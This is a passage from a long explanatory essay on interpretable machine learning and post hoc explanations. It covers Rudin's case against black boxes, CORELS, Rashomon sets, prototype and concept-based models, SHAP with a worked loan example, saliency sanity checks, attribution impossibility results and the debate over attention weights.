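Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require a solely automated decision, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer consulted a score but made the decision himself. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would still govern a fully automated refusal. Article 86 settles the old argument over whether EU legislation should use the word "explanation", but it doesn't specify a method or require a model people can read.

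The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a refused borrower probably could not rely on it in practice before December 2027.

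## Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

European law lets lenders use black boxes, and Rudin's proposed ban would change little unless equally accurate interpretable models exist. If they do, most reasons for explaining a black box in high-stakes settings disappear. An auditor wouldn't need a surrogate model, and a loan applicant could check the lender's rule herself. The lender might still want to keep its formula secret, but it couldn't claim that secrecy made its predictions more accurate.

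### DARPA's graph

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals contained a graph of learning performance against explainability. In the version that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees are at the more explainable but less accurate end. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, are in between. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

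Rudin objects that this graph isn't based on data. Its axes have no units, and it isn't clear which algorithms would reproduce it. She asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", so they weren't presenting it as a measurement. But other researchers have kept repeating the pattern as fact. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models*, has its own version of the graph and describes the general trend as "the higher the accuracy, the less interpretable".

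The readable models are a subset of all the models a lender could train, so by definition the best of them can't fit the training data better than the best model overall. On new cases, though, a readable model can be more accurate, because a complicated model may have fitted chance patterns in the training data. Only experiments can show how much accuracy a readable model loses, if any.

### The recidivism rule list

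Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. Her strongest claim concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns mean something to people, such as income or the number of past arrests. Her best-known example is the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, which comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper she co-wrote. Their algorithm, CORELS, used ProPublica's records from Broward County to produce this complete model of who will reoffend within two years:

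1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Anyone can see that the model gives a 19-year-old man with no record the same prediction as a man with ten prior offences, which is questionable.

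CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included. The algorithm proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores better.

Angelino and colleagues tested the method by dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part with a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when the researchers counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference doesn't show that the lists were more accurate. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, were about as accurate.

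This is good evidence that COMPAS's long questionnaire added little in Broward County, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, for three reasons. CORELS was trained on the county's own records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS without them. The random forests were given the same coarse categories as the rule lists, such as age bands, so they had little detail to exploit. And 66% isn't very accurate. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's data reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 55% of the time. If nobody can predict reoffending well from these records, a simple model will do about as well as a complicated one.

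The rule lists also wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, as COMPAS did, so a readable model doesn't settle the dispute over race. But readers can see that none of the lists used race, even when it was available. The difference could come from age and criminal history, since black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records.

### When understanding improves accuracy

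Rudin thinks the graph is also misleading because it is based on the idea of running several algorithms on a fixed set of data. In practice, people look at the results, find problems in the data and try again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid that used free-text repair tickets, cable records going back to the 1890s and a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. The most accurate models the team found used only a few meaningful features.

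Rudin doesn't report how large those gains were. A team could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. But if the algorithms are still only 1% apart after the cleaning, there isn't much reason to use the black box.

Rudin's example from lending is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, like the later pneumonia model, and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

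Rudin blames publishing habits for the half-hearted comparisons she criticizes. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to leave out strong simple baselines. Researchers who invent interpretable models, including Rudin, have the same incentive.

### Wider comparisons

Older comparisons mostly found that interpretable models were slightly less accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two later studies. Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 tasks in drug research and found that opaque ones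 were more accurate, but not by much. Bell and colleagues (2022) studied public policy problems and found no direct trade-off.

Bell and colleagues also found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain. This is a problem for both DARPA's graph and Rudin's reply to it, because both depend on the assumption that we can tell from a model's type how understandable it is.

In recent results, how much accuracy a readable model loses depends heavily on the task and on which readable models the researchers try. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scores 0.701 and XGBoost, a black-box model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, scores 0.716. On another, the scores are 0.358 and 0.974, though a single decision tree reaches 0.932. The better of logistic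 regression and the decision tree trails XGBoost by between 0.015 and 0.190, depending on the dataset, and a lender facing the largest gap would have to choose between readability and accuracy.

Additive models often do better than either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against a trade-off, though limited mainly to additive models. Mathias Kraus, who co-wrote the comparison, helped to develop one of the additive models that performed best in it. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional models, and they reported "no strict trade-off" in their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

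Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They compared the methods with one another rather than with black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, but they do show other drawbacks. When the task was to predict a number, additive models and a method that searches for a short formula tended to do best. When the task was to choose between two classes, as in lending, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which method would be. A lender would therefore have to try several. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train.

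*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) is the most recent comparison. Its method starts with TabICLv2, a large network that makes predictions about a new table from its labelled rows, without further training. The method fits one linear model to the network's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then finds the training rows whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the new case, and fits a linear correction to them. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models.

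Over 386 evaluations, this method trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points. It beat CatBoost, another black box built from trees, in 266 of them. Whether a 1.1-point gap is small enough to accept depends on the use. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year would make 1,100 more mistakes if its accuracy fell by that much.

The method resembles LIME, except that here the linear model makes the decision. The auditor's linear fit wrongly predicted that the lender would refuse someone with an income of 4 and one missed payment. If the lender had used that fit to decide, the explanation would have been faithful, but because of the fit's error, the lender would have refused the applicant a loan that the original rule granted.

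Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the feature contributions don't explain how the network chose the similar rows or how the features shaped the fitted weights. An applicant could see how much her income lowered her score, but not why income had that weight in her case.

### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's explanation of why a simple model can match a complicated one builds on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that very different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. But Breiman thought that accuracy generally required more complex models, and he didn't conclude that people should use simple ones.

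The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R(ε) = all f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F whose error L(f) is at most L(f*) + ε, where f* is the best model in the class and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) measure the size of this set by the *Rashomon ratio*, which is its volume divided by the volume of the whole class. If the class has 1,000 possible rules and 50 of them are in the set, the ratio is 5%.

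Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large and its members make varied predictions, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. In the loan example, for instance, the lender's full rule and the auditor's shorter surrogate disagree on 2% of applicants, those who earn at least 8 and have missed at least two payments. Suppose the lender wants to predict who will repay, and 60% of these people do. The full rule approves them all and is correct for 1.2% of all applicants, while the surrogate refuses them all and is correct for 0.8%. The surrogate is therefore 0.4 percentage points less accurate. If the full rule is the most accurate available and ε is one percentage point, both rules belong to the Rashomon set.

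If everyone in this group repaid, the surrogate would be two points worse and would fall outside the set. It qualifies only because repayment in the group is hard to predict. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops this idea, arguing that a complicated model's extra detail is worth less when outcomes are noisy, so people who suspect noise in their data should expect simpler models to do well. In its experiments on 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was larger for simpler classes of decision trees and linear models.

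In the same example, the surrogate refuses every high earner with two missed payments, including the 60% who would have repaid. A regulator who compared only overall accuracy would miss this because the two figures are similar, but anyone who read both rules would see it.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that a simpler model exists, but only under certain assumptions. Roughly, simple models must be spread widely enough among the complicated ones that any large set of good models will include some. If no simple model comes close to any of the good ones, even a large set won't include a simple model. Rudin presents her own version as a suspicion about what often happens. When many different algorithms score about the same on a dataset, this suggests that the set of good models is large but doesn't measure its size.

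Even if a good simple model exists, finding it is generally a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute. Simple models are also not always interpretable, as Lipton pointed out about models with anonymous features.

### Prototype networks for images

The argument is weakest for photographs. A clear picture of a bird leaves little doubt about the species, so noise may not cancel the advantage of a complicated model. No short rule about individual pixels will identify a sparrow, either. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and for images she proposes keeping the network but changing how it reaches its final answer.

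The bird-recognition networks that she and her colleagues built, called prototype networks, do this by adding a special layer at the end. During training, this layer selects parts of the training pictures to serve as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new picture, the network measures how closely its parts resemble each prototype, and computes

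score for a class = Σ (weight of prototype × similarity to prototype)

The network predicts the class with the highest score. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they started from, though they are harder to train. She regards their explanations as real rather than post hoc because the similarities determine the prediction.

That is true of the last step, but the similarities come from ordinary network layers that a person can't follow. The network's output doesn't show whether it matched two throats on colour, texture, shape or something no person would notice. Rudin herself writes tentatively that one prototype "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". Prototypes add a useful comparison, but much of her complaint about saliency maps still applies to them.

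Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to verify claims of inherent interpretability therefore applies here too. A researcher could change only the colour of the throat and see whether the similarity score changes as a person would expect. If it doesn't, the prototype is a plausible label that doesn't explain how the model computes the score.

### Language models with built-in concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply a similar design to text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their team at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to restore hidden words in a text, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word.

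They first needed a vocabulary of concepts. An automatic system extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents, ranging from broad topics such as politics to matters of style such as sarcasm, and then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. Steerling-8B learned from this labelled text. Between the main body of the network and its output, the designers inserted a layer that represents these concepts. The model's score for each possible token y is then an exact sum:

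score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. In an invented example, the model might give the word "guilty" a score of 2.2, made up of 2.1 from the concept of criminal trials, −0.3 from sport and 0.4 left over. Removing the first concept at this layer would lower the score by exactly 2.1. An operator can also turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes, without retraining it.

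Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the models also differ in training and design. In a better test, they compared smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small penalty that didn't grow with scale, while the models became better at recognising the concepts. These are the developers' own figures, and the pattern may not hold for models much larger than those tested.

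A concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The sum would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what contributed to it.

The developers of Steerling-8B define an inherently interpretable model as one that can reliably answer particular questions about its output, and they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". By Lipton's standards, Steerling-8B is far too large to be simulatable. It is only partly decomposable, because the concepts in the final sum have names but the calculations that produce those concepts do not.

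Rudin's standard is harder to apply. In 2018 she counted a range of models as interpretable, including some with only light constraints on their form, and Steerling-8B could be one of those. It does not meet the stricter definition that she, Moshkovitz and colleagues adopted in their 2026 position paper on foundations, which requires an interpretable model to have explicit decision logic and be simple enough for a person to grasp.

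The same paper concedes that many modern models, including language models, "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them. This is compatible with Rudin's earlier statement that she had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. For example, a lender could decide on loans with a short rule and use a language model to answer applicants' questions. Anyone who wanted to know why the language model gave a particular answer would probably have to rely on a post hoc explanation.

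## Whether feature attributions describe the model

People who have to explain a model after training often use feature attributions. Of the 34 people in the main results of Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 24 had used them, and together they named 16 techniques. These techniques can give different scores for the same output of the same model, so it isn't obvious which, if any, to believe.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

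Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), one of the best-known feature attribution techniques, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the *Shapley value* from game theory, which divides a team's winnings according to how much each player adds. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

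How much a player adds depends on who has already joined the team, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which the players could join:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

φᵢ is the score of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of S. v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

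Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only scores of their type with three properties:

- *Local accuracy.* The scores and the baseline add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness.* A feature that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency.* If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

They also show that LIME's linear fit gives the same scores if it weights the altered copies in one particular way. With LIME's usual weights, the scores can violate local accuracy or consistency.

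The proof doesn't establish SHAP as the single correct answer, because it takes the definition of v(S) as given. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what to put in its place. Each choice has its own unique set of scores, and the three properties don't determine which choice to make.

### One refusal, several attributions

We can compare the refused applicant, (3, 2), with a reference applicant, (5, 0), and fill in any missing feature with the reference applicant's value. We can then repeat this with (9, 0) as the reference applicant. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

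| Features taken from the refused applicant | Reference (5, 0) | Reference (9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0): 1 | (9, 0): 1 |
| Income only | (3, 0): 0 | (3, 0): 0 |
| Missed payments only | (5, 2): 0 | (9, 2): 1 |
| Both | (3, 2): 0 | (3, 2): 0 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each change counts for half. In each line below, the first bracket is the change when the feature joins first, and the second is the change when it joins after the other one. With the reference (5, 0), the scores are

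income: ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½

missed payments: ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½

With the reference (9, 0), they are

income: ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 1) = −1

missed payments: ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 0

Both pairs add up to −1, the difference between refusal and approval.

A simpler method starts from the refused applicant and resets one feature at a time to its reference value. With the reference (5, 0), resetting her income gives (5, 2), and resetting her missed payments gives (3, 0). The lender still refuses her in both cases, so both features score 0.

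The lender's rule was the same throughout, and none of these scores is a mistake. The first pair divides up the difference between this applicant and someone with an income of 5 and no missed payments. The second does the same for someone who earns 9. The two zeros show that neither change would have been enough alone. But a score can mislead people who read it as the answer to a different question. For example, the applicant might see the 0 for missed payments in the second pair and wrongly conclude that the lender ignores them.

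SHAP usually averages over many reference cases. If half of them were (5, 0) and half were (9, 0), income would score −¾ and missed payments −¼. These averages don't show that missed payments matter in only one of the two comparisons.

Correlated features make the choice harder. Suppose the form also asks for a postcode, which the lender ignores. Half of all applicants earn 9 and live in the north, half earn 3 and live in the south, and everyone has missed two payments. The lender approves the northerners and refuses the southerners. There are two ways to score a refused southerner:

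- If we fill in missing features independently of the ones we keep, income scores −½ and the postcode scores 0.
- If we average only over applicants who share the features we keep, income and the postcode score −¼ each, because everyone with her postcode is refused.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often use the first as an approximation. The first describes the lender's rule better, while the second describes what can be inferred about the likely decision from her postcode, which Rudin would call a trend. However, the first requires running the model on people who don't exist, such as northerners who earn 3. This is harmless for a simple rule, but a neural network might give strange outputs for cases unlike any in its training data.

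### Testing saliency maps on random networks

A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and comparing the new map for an image with the original at each stage. They used a large network for classifying photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

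In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, so it did no better than chance on new images. The paper then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. But *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

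With integrated gradients, the method that compares an input with a reference input, a person could still make out the bird in one photograph after several rounds of randomization. But many scores had changed sign, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remained visible partly because this method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the reference. If the input is a white digit on a black background and the reference image is black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so only the digit can show up.

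The tests can rule out a method but can't show that it is faithful to the model. A program that drew random dots would pass, because no two of its maps would match.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map for the trained network will highlight the digit. A random network might also respond mostly to the digit, so the two maps could be similar, and the method could fail the check, even if it describes both networks accurately. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test.

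They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one.

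This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The evidence is mostly a few example maps, though, and with 77% accuracy the network may sometimes have relied on the wrong photograph. Adebayo and colleagues' practical warning still applies to ordinary pictures of single objects, where guided backpropagation may produce the same map for a good network and a useless one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the version of the test that starts at the output layer.

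### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed encountered conflicting explanations in their everyday work. Krishna and colleagues wanted researchers to develop measures that would help people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' more recent survey suggests that most people still don't use such measures. Sixteen of the 34 respondents chose a method partly because it was popular. To evaluate explanations, 15 compared them with expert knowledge and 13 used sanity checks. Comparison with expert knowledge can expose a badly broken model, but it favours the most plausible explanation.

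*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. This would spare users some confusion, but it changes the model without showing which explanation of the original was right. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two methods can share a fault. In the loan example, a lender could make the methods agree by adopting a rule in which income and missed payments have separate effects, but some applicants would then get different decisions.

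Explanations can also conflict because the models differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose applicants' incomes and savings rise and fall together. One training run might produce a model that relies on income, while another produces an equally accurate model that relies on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change between runs, so a stable ranking will be wrong about at least one of them. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

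The core proof is four lines long, and its author has had a computer check a formal version, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the definitions. The conclusion matters most to someone who wants to learn about the world from a model, since she needs to know whether income or savings is the real influence. An auditor examining the one model a lender uses may not care what another training run would have produced.

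### An impossibility theorem

Even for a single model, an attribution may fail to answer a simple question, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output on the baseline cases.
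- A *linear* method treats features separately when the model does. If the model just adds up a function of income and a function of missed payments, income gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose three models score applicants from 0 to 1 using only income, and we compare an applicant who earns 3 with a reference applicant who earns 5. Because income is the only feature, completeness alone determines its attribution, which is the score at 3 minus the score at 5.

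| | Score at 3 | Score at 3.4 | Score at 5 | Attribution to income | Effect of a small pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Score rises |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Score falls |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | Score rises |

A small pay rise has opposite effects in models A and B, which have the same attribution, and the same effect in models A and C, which have different attributions. The attribution correctly describes how the applicant's score differs from the reference applicant's, but it depends on what happens at 5, and the applicant wants to know what happens just above 3.

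Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, for any chosen behaviour near the case, the class of possible models must include one that behaves that way there and follows a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second condition.

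To see what follows, suppose an auditor uses attributions to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with income. Her *specificity* is how often she is right about models whose score rises, and her *sensitivity* is how often she is right about models whose score falls, taking the worst case each time. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

She could get a total of 1 by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

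This guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common. They prove that for a simple family of curves, with one number chosen at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the change and identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

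SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some, but not all, of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method was close to chance. The image results are less worrying than they look, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature. Someone looking at a saliency map usually wants to know about a region, such as the snow behind a wolf, and a method could be right about the region but wrong about single pixels.

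Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a study of which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be dropped. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem may not strictly apply if each rule is either kept or dropped, because the proof is for features with a continuous range and would extend only to those with more than a few values. But the inference is still unsafe. Suppose dropping either of two rules alone raises the result by 1, while dropping both leaves it unchanged. Each rule then has a Shapley value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, even though dropping it alone changes the result.

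The theorem leaves several reliable approaches. If the model is linear, attributions describe it correctly. If the user only wants to know about very small changes, the gradient is enough. For larger changes, she can skip the attribution and query the model directly. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

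1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. However, the number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, they calculate that it takes about 20,000 queries to pass 90%.

Querying is easy in the loan example, where the auditor's nine nearby applications were enough to show that the applicant needed both changes.

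### Attributions as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju treat attribution methods as ways of fitting a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a particular case. On this view, the methods differ mainly in which neighbourhood they use, so we should expect them to disagree. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and her co-authors also prove that for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, there is always some neighbourhood where the attribution doesn't match the model.

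We can see both points by turning the refused applicant's scores back into predictions, using the reference (5, 0). Each method gives an additive model that starts from the refused applicant's prediction and adds a fixed amount for each feature reset to its reference value. That amount is ½ for the Shapley method and 0 for the method that resets one feature at a time.

| Applicant | Lender's decision | Shapley version | One-at-a-time version |
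|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley version gives the correct output for the two applicants being compared but the wrong output for the two in between. The other version is correct whenever a single feature changes, and its errors appear when both change. No additive model, including the auditor's linear fit, can give the correct output for all four applicants.

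This view is more hopeful than Bilodeau and colleagues' because it suggests that someone who knows which changes she cares about can look for a method that fits them. But Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because they show that complete and linear methods can fail close to the case being explained, where people expect a local explanation to work.

### Whether there is a correct attribution

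If attributions can disagree without any of them being mistaken, there may be no correct one. Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explanations do have a ground truth, which is the causal model of the system. Karimi thinks the field's problems persist because researchers aren't looking for it. These problems include conflicting measures of quality, failed sanity checks, and the fact that people can build models whose attributions conceal what drives them.

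A *structural causal model* lists the variables in a system, specifies an equation for how each depends on the others, and gives the probability of each combination of outside influences. Karimi divides the questions people ask about AI into six kinds. Two are about the data, two are about how the model works, and two are about why it made a particular decision and what would have changed it. He offers proofs that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for answering them all.

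The proof of sufficiency is nearly true by definition. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, so anyone who has that model can give such answers. He denies that this is a tautology and compares it to the best possible classifier, an ideal that researchers approximate but never reach. An ideal can be useful, but the proof doesn't show that this is the right one.

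The proof of necessity assumes most of its conclusion. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. He concludes that any model that differs from the true one must get at least one question wrong, which is the same claim applied to one pair of models. The result also concerns all six questions together, so someone with a particular question may do well with a false model. For example, the auditor's surrogate omits the rule about incomes of 8, but it correctly predicts that the lender would approve (4, 1).

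In the full proof, Karimi argues, question by question, that data from passive observation can't provide the answers. This point is important for the world, where two things may go together because of a hidden common cause, but it has less force for a model that people can test. An auditor who submits applications sets the income herself, so no hidden cause can explain why the decision changes with it.

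Karimi's argument is strongest when applied to advice about what to do, and there it supports Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's criticism of counterfactual explanations. An applicant needs both the lender's rule and a causal model of her own life to know whether getting a degree would lead to loan approval.

For attributions, though, the loan example is a difficulty for Karimi. We know the lender's rule completely, including the effect of every possible change to the two features. From the rule we can calculate −½ and −½ for one comparison, −1 and 0 for another, and 0 and 0 for single changes, but we can't work out which comparison the applicant has in mind. We can use the causal model to find the correct answer only after someone has asked a definite question. Karimi comes close to accepting this when he writes that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the person wants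 to do with it. He allows that scores based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases.

Madsen and colleagues define an attribution's faithfulness relative to a chosen set of changes to the model's input or internal state. The scores must predict the effects of those changes to within a stated margin, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states. In the loan example, the one-at-a-time scores meet the first condition for changes to a single feature, and the Shapley scores meet it for changing both features together. Neither set of scores meets it for all of these changes unless the margin is large.

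The second condition concerns inputs unlike the training data. When LIME turns part of a photograph grey, the output may change because the patch contained something important or because the training data contained no grey patches. Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B was trained to restore hidden words, so hiding a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Julius Adebayo, who led the work on sanity checks, is one of its developers. Because of this training, a word's score has a clearer meaning, which is how much the output changes when that word is hidden. A user who wants to know the effect of replacing the word with a different one would still have to make the change and run the model again.

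## Whether a network's internals or its own words explain it

A feature attribution relates a network's output to its input and leaves out what happens in between. Two other kinds of explanation seem to come closer to the network's actual reasoning. One describes the network's internal parts and what they do, and the other is the text a language model writes about how it reached an answer. Researchers first argued over the internal kind in 2019, focusing on attention weights.

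### Attention weights

A text classifier with attention works in three steps. It turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state, h_t. It then gives each hidden state a weight α_t, where the weights add up to 1. Finally, it computes its prediction from the weighted average

h = Σ α_t × h_t

Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the prediction.

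Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither held consistently.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, so the two rankings put just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Across their datasets, the averages ran from 0.08 to 0.47. Gradients agreed better with a third measure, the change in output when a word is deleted. Jain and Wallace claimed that attention's poor agreement with both measures should worry people who rely on it, but not that either measure showed a word's true importance.

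For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for very different attention weights that gave almost the same output. The network gave a film review containing the phrase "waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". The researchers found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. An exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When a patient had diabetes, a few words usually indicated it, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

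A made-up example shows how this can happen. In a classifier with two possible answers, each hidden state in effect has its own score, and the network averages these scores using the attention weights. Suppose the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. Putting all the weight on either one gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^4.6), or about 0.01. The scores can match because the network has already processed the whole review, so the hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and in a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

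The weight on "was" therefore accurately shows how much the network draws on the hidden state at that position, but that hidden state is not only about the word "was".

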